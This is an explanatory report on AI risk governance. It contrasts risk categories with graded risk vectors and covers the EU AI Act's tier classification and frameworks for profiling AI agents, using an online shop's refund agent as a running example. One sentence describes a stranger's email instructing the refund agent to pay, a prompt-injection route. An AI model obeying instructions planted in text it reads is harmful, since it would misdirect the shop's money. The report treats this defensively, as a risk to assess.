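# Risk vectors and risk categories in AI governance

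## What risk vectors and risk categories are

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards and company rules that determine who may build or use an AI system, and under what conditions. Most of it is based on risk. Regulators need a way to describe the risks so they can set stricter rules for more dangerous systems, and companies that build those systems need one to decide where to put safeguards.

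Risk categories and risk vectors are two ways of describing AI risk. A risk category is a named class, such as "privacy", "cyber offence" or "high-risk", to which someone assigns a system or a danger. A risk vector is one attribute through which risk arises, such as how much a system may decide without asking a person, and an assessor judges each attribute separately. Few published frameworks use the phrase "risk vector". *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues for governing AI systems by such attributes but calls them "dimensions". International standards use the term "risk sources", and AI companies' safety frameworks refer mostly to "capabilities".

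Suppose an online shop sets up an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools) to handle complaints. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and drafts refunds, and a member of staff approves each one. Some months later the shop is happy with the drafts and lets the agent pay refunds of up to 200 dollars without approval, while larger ones still go to staff. The system is still a customer-service tool, so its category stays the same if systems are sorted by purpose. A description of its attributes would change, but only in the amount the agent may pay without approval.

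### From hazard to harm

Standards bodies define risk in two conflicting ways. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which guides writers of safety standards, counts only harm and measures risk by how probable and how severe that harm is. The EU's AI Act defines risk similarly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer Guide 51 for the most capable AI systems because they consider protecting people the main objective there. In assessing the refund agent, the shop could count both faster service and misdirected payments under ISO 31000, but only misdirected payments under Guide 51. This report uses risk in the safety sense, to mean the possibility of harm.

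The standards also name the stages by which harm comes about. Suppose that the agent now pays small refunds alone:

- The **hazard**, a potential source of harm, is that the agent can send money.
- The shop's database still holds an old bank account that a customer once shared with a former partner. This is a **risk source**, the wider term for anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination.
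- The **event**, a change in circumstances, is that the agent pays a 180-dollar refund into the old account.
- The **consequence**, the outcome of the event, is that the customer goes without the money and the shop has to pay again or try to recover it.

A **control** is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. The stale record was already in the database when staff approved every refund, but one of them might have noticed the old account. The shop removed that control when it let the agent pay refunds under the limit without staff approval.

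Writers differ over how far to separate hazards from other risk sources. Ziosi and colleagues reserve "hazard" for things with an inherent capacity to harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen, and count poor data or unclear decision authority among the other sources. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, treat "hazard" and "risk source" as essentially synonymous. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, considers the line partly subjective and draws it at what a model can do. In one of Chin's chains, the hazard is a model with knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the event is the release of such an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls this knowledge a hazard rather than a harm because it can also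 serve medical research. In the refund case, the label matters little, but anyone who looked only for hazards could easily miss the old bank record, because it is harmless in itself and becomes dangerous only in combination with an agent that can pay.

### What taxonomies are for

A taxonomy is an organised set of classes with a rule for what goes into each. People use taxonomies of AI risk to find and compare risks and to assign duties.

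The first use of a list of risk categories is to find risks. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue of risk sources as a checklist for engineers, who are less likely to overlook a danger if they work through a long list. They add that the catalogue is not exhaustive. Ziosi and colleagues report a related worry from Koessler and Schuett, who studied risk-assessment methods for advanced AI, that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness when there is little empirical data behind it. A list written for chatbots may not cover an agent that pays out money, so a shop could check every item and still miss the risks of using one.

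Comparing lists of AI risks requires a shared vocabulary, which the field has lacked. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives "privacy" as an example. One author uses the word for a model that leaks personal details from its training data and another uses it for freedom from government surveillance, so a reader who compares their lists will think they agree. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies use a catalogue of risks that IBM built partly to provide a shared vocabulary. A company identifies the risks relevant to its planned use, decides how to reduce them, and can record which of the others do not apply.

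Lawmakers use classes to assign duties, as the EU's AI Act does when it ties a fixed set of obligations to a risk tier. Overlap between classes is a bigger problem here than in other uses, because a company has to know which obligations it is under. In a checklist, the worst outcome of overlap is that an engineer considers the same danger twice. Slattery and colleagues observed that many existing taxonomies of AI risk accept overlap in exchange for broad coverage, so a regulator cannot attach rules to them as they stand.

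### Three meanings of "vector"

Computer security borrowed the word "vector" from biology, where it means a carrier of disease, such as a mosquito. An *attack vector* is the route by which an attacker gets into a system. Incoming email is an attack vector for the refund agent, because a stranger can send a message that instructs the agent to pay. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of risks where AI systems meet the management of digital identities and credentials, also applies the term to failures that involve no attacker. It gives each of its 37 sub-categories a severity rating and a primary "attack or failure vector".

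"Vector" can also mean a graded attribute. Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and *Prioritizing patching*, a guide to such tools from the security company Sophos, uses "vector" for everything that the rater grades. The current version of CVSS has eleven vectors. One is "privileges required", which can be none, low or high. Another is "attack vector", the route of attack, which can be network, adjacent, local or physical.

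In mathematics, a vector is the whole ordered list of values, (v₁, v₂, …, vₙ), and CVSS also uses the word in this sense. According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a "vector string" is a compressed text of all the values used to derive a score. Under an older version of the system, the string for a flaw in a web server might be AV:N/AC:L/Au:N/C:P/I:P/A:C. This string means that an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, exploit it easily without logging in, read and alter some data, and shut the server down completely. The page emphasizes that the score measures severity and is "not a measure of risk". The same flaw matters more on a bank's server than on a machine nobody uses, and the basic string doesn't include where the server is used.

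In this report, a risk vector always means one graded attribute. A system's *profile* lists its values on all the vectors chosen for it. A short profile of the refund agent might be "reads text from strangers, sees account records, pays nothing on its own". After the shop's decision, the last value changes to "pays up to 200 dollars on its own", and the other two stay the same.

Frameworks use terms such as "vector" and "dimension" inconsistently. Huwyler's (2025) taxonomy of "threat vectors", in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, is a list of nine categories. A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, uses "risk vectors" for risk subcategories. "Dimension" also has more than one meaning. Chin's seven dimensions are attributes, such as whether anyone intended the harm, while the dimensions in IBM's catalogue, such as fairness and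 accuracy, are groups into which Bagehorn and colleagues sort individual risks.

A more reliable test is to apply the list to a single system or risk. If only one or two items apply, the items are categories. If the system or risk has a value on every item, they are vectors. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since anyone can rewrite a category as an attribute with the values yes and no. But the shop can't tell from a "yes" beside "fraud" what to change, whereas it can lower the limit in "pays up to 200 dollars alone".

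### One collection of risks, classified twice

The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain, applies both approaches to the same material. In the version published in 2026, Slattery and colleagues had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, keeping the original wording as far as they could. The total counts entries in those frameworks, some as broad as "privacy risks" and others much narrower, so it is not a count of separate dangers.

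Their *causal taxonomy* describes how a risk comes about, by three attributes:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system makes the decision or takes the action that causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, the point at which an AI system goes into use.

Each attribute also has the value "other" for mixed or unclear cases. A risk takes exactly one value on each attribute, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations. Entity, intent and timing are therefore risk vectors in the sense used here, and "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" is a small profile of how a harm comes about, not of a system.

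The *domain taxonomy* sorts the same risks by subject. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. They divide into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". When a risk fitted several domains, the coders chose the most relevant one.

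Slattery and colleagues wanted a common frame of reference, but found that a single scheme would not work because the frameworks they had collected were of two kinds. Some dealt with how, when or why an AI system might become dangerous. Others listed particular hazards and harms without going into causes. A heading like "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" cuts across many entries in a list that runs from misuse to noisy training data, and "noisy training data" is too narrow to be a general kind of cause. So they built two intersecting taxonomies, one for causes and one for domains of hazard and harm. They based the causal taxonomy on a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the domain taxonomy on a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, revising each until it could take in all the relevant risks.

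Using both together, a user can answer questions that can't be answered with either one alone, such as which fraud risks involve no human intent. The coding also shows what earlier authors worried about, though not how often harm occurs. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. The average framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, which supports the warning about checklists and completeness.

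The refund agent example shows that changing a system can change a risk's causal description without changing its domain. A mistaken refund belongs to the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations, under "lack of capability or robustness", whether or not staff approve the payment. In its causal description, the entity is "AI" if the agent pays alone, but "other", which covers interaction between people and AI, if an employee approves a refund the agent drafted. A swindler's email is harder to assign to a domain, because it could count as fraud or as an attack on an AI system, but its causal description is clear: human, intentional, post-deployment.

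*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes the pair as one taxonomy of sources and one of consequences. Gipiškis and colleagues, writing about an earlier version, objected that the split is not clean, because a domain such as "AI system safety, failures and limitations" can itself be a cause. They seem to be right, and the 2026 version keeps that domain. One of its subdomains is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which in Chin's chain would be the hazard, several steps before anyone comes to harm. The name of the domain for malicious actors also implies intent. Gipiškis and colleagues would separate a list that contains only harms from a set of attributes that describe only risk sources. This is tidier, but they offer it as a framework and do not claim that it is complete.

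*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from news reports, already uses this combination. It gives each incident one of four risk levels from the EU's AI Act, one or more of the MIT domains, and a value for entity, intent and timing. It drops the value "other", which leaves two values for each of those three variables and therefore eight causal types. This makes the data cleaner, but whoever labels the refund that the agent drafted and the employee approved must name only one of them as the cause.

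The Repository has acknowledged limits. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way. It also does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact. In the shop example, the classification does not reflect how much the agent can spend. The entity, intent, timing and domain would be the same if the agent could pay 20,000 dollars on its own instead of 200.

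## How category systems assign duties, and where they misclassify

The EU's AI Act places most of the duties attached to its risk tiers on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and sorts them by capability, partly according to whether their training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

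A system's tier depends mainly on its *intended purpose*, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May and open for comment until 23 July, explain how to apply this test. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but it had apparently not done so by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators will probably still start from them.

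### Sorting a system, step by step

A provider first has to check that its system isn't banned under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which prohibits practices such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation. Some of the bans depend on where the system is used. An employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside workplaces and schools, the same software is legal but classified as high-risk.

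In 2026 the EU also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a provider breaks the ban by intending a system to produce such material, or by selling, without adequate safeguards, a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it. An image generator's legality can therefore depend on its filters and on how its developers trained it to refuse requests.

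If no ban applies, the provider checks two routes into the high-risk tier. The first, Article 6(1), covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The Omnibus narrowed "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that only makes a lift faster or more convenient no longer qualifies as one.

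Article 6(2) covers standalone systems and refers to Annex III, which names eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses listed under each area are high-risk. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport is not listed, because it only verifies that the traveller is the passport's owner. If the gate also compares the face with a database of criminals, it becomes a remote identification system, which is high-risk.

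A system on the high-risk list is still high-risk when a human makes the final decision, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The European Commission gives the example of a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefits.

Article 6(3) then exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision. The provider has to show that its system does at least one of four things:

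- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of a finished human activity, for instance by polishing a text.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

A small difference in what a chatbot does can determine whether it qualifies for the exemption. When an official is deciding on an application for healthcare benefits, a chatbot that tells the official the applicant's age can qualify, but one that answers legal questions about how the rules apply to that applicant can't, because its answers shape the decision.

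A system can never use the exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of their lives such as behaviour, health or finances. For other systems, the provider decides whether a condition applies. Under the draft guidelines, the provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to escape the rules. But a system needs to meet only one of the conditions to be exempt, and nobody separately assesses how much harm it could do.

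The last check is Article 50, which requires transparency. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, and must mark synthetic content. This tier overlaps with the high-risk one, so a recruitment chatbot can fall under both.

### Duties and dates

| Outcome | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody may market the system or use it for the banned practice | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the bans added in 2026 |
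| High-risk, Annex III | Risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment; some deployers must also assess effects on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, Annex I | Broadly the same provider duties, alongside the product's own safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; mark synthetic content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by certain systems already on the market |
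| None of these | Support staff in learning about AI, a duty that covers all tiers | Already applies |

The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Before the Omnibus, the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, so the standards are the easiest way to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

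Other parts are also recent or unfinished. The Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before those duties began (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). In November, the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for the fundamental rights assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

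Compliance costs rise sharply when a product is classified as high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a study of German startups, cites a 2021 estimate made for the Commission that a company of 50 people would spend 216,000 to 319,000 euros on compliance in the first year for one high-risk product. A provider whose product falls just outside the high-risk tier avoids nearly all of this cost.

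### General-purpose systems and agents

Classification by purpose works best when a system has a single purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that companies regularly ask whether general-purpose tools such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because someone could use them for a listed purpose.

According to the European Commission, whether an assistant is high-risk depends on how the provider presents it. If the provider markets the assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and it is high-risk. This applies especially when those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding the screening of job applicants in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show a manager using the assistant to screen them.

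This is a reasonable way to stop providers from disclaiming uses that they encourage. But two products with identical capabilities can fall into different tiers because their makers describe them differently. That makes more sense as a rule about responsibility, since a provider can control what it promises its customers, but it would be hard to defend as a measurement of risk. A customer who adapts an ordinary assistant to a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties.

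The draft covers AI agents under the heading of complex systems. Suppose a company divides a recruitment tool into three modules: one extracts facts from CVs, one compares them with the job description, and one ranks the applicants. Alone, the first might count as a narrow procedural task. The European Commission would treat all three as one high-risk system because their joint output influences who gets an interview. It would also treat agents that coordinate through linked actions as one high-risk system if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Only parts that are separable and do not feed into the decision would fall outside the high-risk system.

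These rules define where an agent begins and ends for legal purposes, without grading what it can do. Whether a system falls in the Annex III tier does not depend on how freely it can act without approval, which tools it can use or how much money it can spend, though a provider may have to address these once the system is in the tier.

### The refund agent's tier

The online shop can take its refund agent through the same steps. While staff approve every payment, the agent has no banned purpose and is not part of a regulated product, and refunding customers is not an Annex III use. The closest examples in the draft guidelines are systems that handle complaints about loan decisions and systems that process health insurance claims. The Commission considers neither a high-risk use, as long as the complaints system does not judge whether someone is creditworthy. Article 50 may apply if the agent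 writes to customers.

Then the shop lets the agent issue refunds of up to 200 dollars without approval. None of the steps depends on who approves a refund or how large it is, so the tier stays the same. If the shop also let the agent answer customers directly, a transparency duty could apply because of the conversation, not the payments.

Compare a change that looks smaller. The shop starts to offer payment in instalments and has the agent estimate which customers will repay. Evaluating a person's creditworthiness is an Annex III use, so the agent would probably become high-risk, even if an employee approved every plan and no plan exceeded 50 dollars. (Probably, because the draft covers loans and credit in general but leaves out some kinds, such as travel loans.)

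The low tier for refunds fits the Act's aims. The high-risk tier is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a refusal of credit can shut someone out of housing, which a misdirected refund rarely does. Data protection and consumer law still apply to the shop. But a manager can't tell from the tier whether the agent needs a spending limit.

Under the Act, a system that sets a customer's health insurance premium is high-risk, but one that checks whether a claim is valid or how much to pay is not. The Commission accepts that claims processing can affect how people benefit from their insurance, but reads the Act's list of high-risk uses as covering only risk assessment and pricing. Yet a patient whose insurer wrongly rejects a claim for treatment could easily be worse off than one who pays a slightly higher premium. A system that flags applications for public sickness benefits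 as possible fraud is also high-risk, even though a case handler takes over once it has flagged one. These differences follow from the wording of the list, and it is hard to see how they reflect the amount of harm.

### How well people can classify real systems

Evidence on classification in practice is limited. A 2023 appliedAI study of 106 AI systems classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, while the classification of the other 40% was unclear. The study used a draft of the EU AI Act that lawmakers later changed, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

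For its later study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe collected public descriptions of 628 German AI startups, covering 2,451 use cases. A language model helped classify each use case under the adopted Act, and legal experts reviewed the results. Each startup then received the class of its riskiest use case. The researchers could not classify 69 startups, because the descriptions lacked detail or the class depended on how customers would use the product. Of the remaining 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties without being high-risk, and 48.3% were low-risk. None had a prohibited system. The high-risk share of the full sample would be 34% if all 69 unclassified startups were high-risk and 23% if none were.

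The institute found that 25.4% of the German startups it studied had at least one high-risk application. This is compatible with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, although the institute concludes that the estimate does not hold for German startups. The institute counted companies rather than applications, and the startups had about four use cases each. If 7% of use cases were high-risk and they were spread at random, a startup with four would have a 25% chance of having at least one (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25). A company's use cases probably resemble each other, so the true share of applications may well be higher than 7%. The 25.4% figure is better evidence of how many companies will have to deal with the high-risk rules than of how many applications are high-risk.

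The study is also slightly out of date. It predates the draft guidelines and was written in the expectation that the Omnibus would change only the timetable. The final law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which could take some startups out of the Annex I group.

In *Self-Service or Not* (2025), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, of the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, studied the people who classify AI systems. They turned the Act into a decision tree inside a web tool. Users first check whether the Act covers the system, then work through prohibited practices, Annex I, Annex III, the exemption, profiling and transparency. Two legal experts checked the logic. Employees of one company with over 100,000 staff then used the tool on 11 AI systems with researchers watching and on 67 alone.

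People in the observed group struggled with terms such as "AI system" and "safety component". They had more trouble with systems that had many functions or were still in development. Several answered incorrectly about prohibited practices because they considered how the system might be misused instead of its intended purpose. Only half of those who gave a rating felt confident using the tool on their own. Among the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about Annex I, which they could answer only if they knew whether any of 20 product laws requires an outside assessment.

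The study measured difficulty and confidence but did not compare participants' answers with a correct classification, so it gives no error rate, and confident participants may still have been wrong. They also worked without the 2026 draft guidelines, which contain many worked examples. Definitions and examples were the support people used most in the tool, while 9% of the unobserved users clicked for an expert's contact details. I expect the guidelines to help with ordinary cases, but less with products that have no settled purpose.

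### What fixed tiers make easier

Some of this difficulty arises because the AI Act is new. Schnitzer and colleagues contrast it with EU rules for medical devices, which also sort products into risk classes but rest on decades of practice. The Act's boundaries should also become clearer as regulators and courts decide cases under it.

Once a category's boundary is clear, a provider can work out its duties before it builds anything, and the answer is the same in every EU country. This helps small companies that have to tell investors what compliance will cost. A clear boundary also limits argument, because a regulator that finds an unassessed system for ranking job applicants has to prove only that its purpose is on the list and no exemption applies, not that the system is dangerous. Much of the evidence is in the system's manual and advertising.

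Tiers also keep compliance costs low for many companies. Nearly half of the startups that appliedAI could classify were low-risk, and they can stop after a short series of questions. Requiring a detailed assessment of every system would impose costs on all of them, often only to confirm that the risk was low.

The exemption addresses the common objection that a list of sensitive uses catches harmless software. A tool that translates benefit applications falls within a listed use, but the provider can take it out of the high-risk tier. However, a provider or regulator can't move a dangerous system into the tier because of its capabilities if its purpose is not on the list. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, and the Act provides for a yearly review, but an amendment takes time and applies to a whole class of systems.

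The guidelines hold providers to the way they present their products, which partly answers the objection that one model has many uses. They do less to address change. If a company gives a system a new, high-risk purpose, the system's class changes and the company can become responsible as a provider. But if the system gains new tools or more freedom to act while its purpose stays the same, as happened with the refund agent, its class may not change.

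### Designing around the boundary

When neighbouring tiers carry very different duties, companies have a reason to design products that fall just inside the tier that costs less to comply with. appliedAI sensibly advises startups to classify early in product planning, to avoid "costly surprises" and later redesigns. If a company drops a feature for scoring job applicants because of the rules, it also removes the risk, which is part of the law's purpose.

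A provider could try to lower a system's risk class without a comparable reduction in risk by splitting the system into modules, adding a nominal human approval step, or writing a disclaimer that its salespeople ignore. Under the draft guidelines, linked modules are assessed together, human involvement alone does not lower the class, and the provider's whole presentation of the product is considered. Regulators can also reclassify a system and impose fines.

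It is harder to stop a company from choosing a real purpose that falls outside the high-risk list. An insurance software firm could build a claims system instead of a pricing system and owe none of the high-risk duties, without deceiving anyone. If claims decisions can hurt patients as much as prices can, enforcement won't fix the problem, because the list itself is wrong.

There is little direct evidence so far of how often companies design around the tiers. appliedAI found no difference in private funding between them, so investors do not yet seem to favour low-risk products, although the institute presents this finding as descriptive, not as proof of what investors want. The high-risk duties have been delayed and do not yet apply. When they begin, the Act will generally exempt systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The delay would therefore give a company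 that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 a reason to avoid major redesigns afterwards, including ones that would make the tool safer.

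## How a system or a risk is described by vectors

The refund agent's tier under the AI Act stayed the same when the shop let it pay up to 200 dollars without approval. A profile would record that change, but the shop first has to decide whether to profile the agent or the harms it might cause, because the two need different vectors. A profile of the agent covers what it does and who supervises it, while a profile of a risk covers how one harm comes about. A single agent can pose many risks. For example, the refund agent might pay into an out-of-date bank account, or it might pay a swindler who writes a convincing email. Intent is a useful vector for comparing these two risks because only the second involves someone who means to cause harm, but it isn't an attribute of the agent.

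### Authority, autonomy and accountability

Engin and Hand describe systems by three dimensions, and propose components from which an assessor could build a measure of each:

- **Decision authority** is about who makes the decision. At one end of the scale the AI system only advises, and at the other it has the right to decide alone within a defined area. The components are the allocation of decision rights, the power to override, final approval and control of resources.
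- **Process autonomy** is how far the system runs without people supervising it or stepping in. The components are the proportion of decisions it makes without approval, the range of actions open to it without authorisation, and its capacity to modify itself.
- **Accountability configuration** is how responsibility for decisions and their results falls on the people and systems that take part. The components are the duty to give explanations, the visibility of actions, the traceability of decisions and how well remedies work when something goes wrong.

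A fraud detector illustrates the difference between authority and autonomy. If it scans a bank's transactions without supervision but only flags suspicious ones for an employee to review, it has high autonomy and little authority. If the bank lets the same software decline transactions, its authority rises, and Engin and Hand would require stronger safeguards.

Authority on paper can also differ from authority in practice. Engin and Hand give the example of a diagnostic system that officially only advises, but clinicians come to trust it so much that they rarely override it. They suggest that hospitals track the override rate. The same could happen at the shop. Staff still approve every refund, but if an employee clicks "approve" on each draft after two seconds, the agent is in effect already deciding.

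Engin and Hand consider the three dimensions separable in theory but often correlated in practice. Some of the dimensions' components overlap even in theory. For example, "final approval" is a component of authority and "the proportion of decisions made without approval" is a component of autonomy, so the shop raises both values when it drops approval for small refunds.

### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each has six grades, from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. In the autonomy scale, the "principal" is the person or group the agent works for.

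| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal, so is not an agent | Can't do a task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates a single task | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
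| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Covers most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Covers all human cognitive tasks |

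Efficacy (E) is an agent's ability to perceive and change its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by considering together how much the agent can change and whether its environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment is a contained one, such as a board game on a computer. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly.

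| Grade | Which agents get it |
|---|---|
| E.0 | Those that only observe, wherever they operate |
| E.1 | Minor impact in a simulation |
| E.2 | Minor impact in a mediated environment, or intermediate impact in a simulation |
| E.3 | Minor impact in a physical environment, intermediate in a mediated one, or comprehensive in a simulation |
| E.4 | Intermediate impact in a physical environment, or comprehensive in a mediated one |
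| E.5 | Comprehensive impact in a physical environment |

Under this grading, full control of a simulation counts the same as a minor effect on the physical world, which is hard to defend if the grade is supposed to track danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grading as a heuristic and suggest that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

The four grades together make up an "agentic profile". A self-driving Waymo car drives without human control but can ask remote staff for help in unusual cases (A.4). It acts on the physical world, often irreversibly, but only in transport (E.4). It has to balance safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route (GC.4), and it can only drive (G.2). A single overall grade would not show that the car can only drive, which matters to a regulator because it suggests that transport rules can cover most of the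 risk.

The two sets of dimensions overlap most clearly on autonomy. Engin and Hand's "control of resources" and "range of actions" also cover some of what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. But Engin and Hand have no dimension for how much harm a wrong decision could do, so a system that picks songs and one that doses patients could have the same profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no dimension for accountability, so their profile of the car would be the same whether or not anyone could reconstruct why it crashed.

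Both sets also lack dimensions for two attributes that matter for the refund agent. These are exposure to text from strangers, which is how a swindler would reach the agent, and access to private records. The environment types do not fit the agent well either. When it sends a refund, no person stands between it and the customer's bank balance, so the environment is not mediated, but no physical object moves.

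Researchers have not settled on a standard list of attributes. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed works and collects eight attributes used in them to define agentic AI. Autonomy and goal complexity appear in most of the works, while "temporal coherence", roughly the ability to stay consistent over time, appears in one. Nearly all of the works are conceptual or legal, so the agreement on autonomy shows what scholars consider important, but it isn't evidence that autonomy predicts harm.

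### What an agent can do and what it may do

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's goal complexity and generality by what it can do, but their autonomy grades also depend on how closely the principal supervises it. Many researchers use "autonomy" to cover both what an agent is capable of doing and what it is permitted to do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy purely as a capability: the most complex class of tasks it can complete from start to finish with acceptable reliability. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and they include Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale among these. That classification is only partly fair, since the scale also specifies when a person stays in control.

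Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A developer could use the same model to build an agent for any of these roles. The agent's range of tools is a separate choice. In its summary of this line of work, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent with few tools and no supervision as having high autonomy and low agency, and one with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback as having low autonomy and high agency.

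*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, 2026) grades a system's capability and its allowed autonomy on separate scales. Capability runs from C1, a model or tool that returns results when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where people carry out the work and call on the agent for single tasks, to A5, where people only set policies. (These A-levels are different from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.) Reviewers first assess capability, which limits the autonomy level. A C3 system, for example, can operate at A3 at most. They then check whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if it isn't, lower the autonomy level until it is. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

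Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems that the company holds below their ceilings:

- One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a whole repair, which makes it C4, but it runs at A3 with a person supervising, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. Most repairs can be reversed, so the company lets it act at all.
- The other helps engineers with oil field operations, where they review about 20,000 reports a year. It is C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source, and once the wrong equipment is down a well, the mistake is largely irreversible.

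These cases show that a company can use two scales in real decisions. Zheng and colleagues give no figures on errors at different levels of permission, so the cases aren't evidence that the decisions prevented accidents.

Assessors have to grade capability and permission separately because they change for different reasons. A new model can suddenly raise capability without any change in permission. The shop instead gave its existing agent a new permission without changing its skills. An assessor who used one combined scale couldn't tell which had changed, and the remedies differ. The shop can withdraw a permission in an afternoon, but it can't easily make a model less capable.

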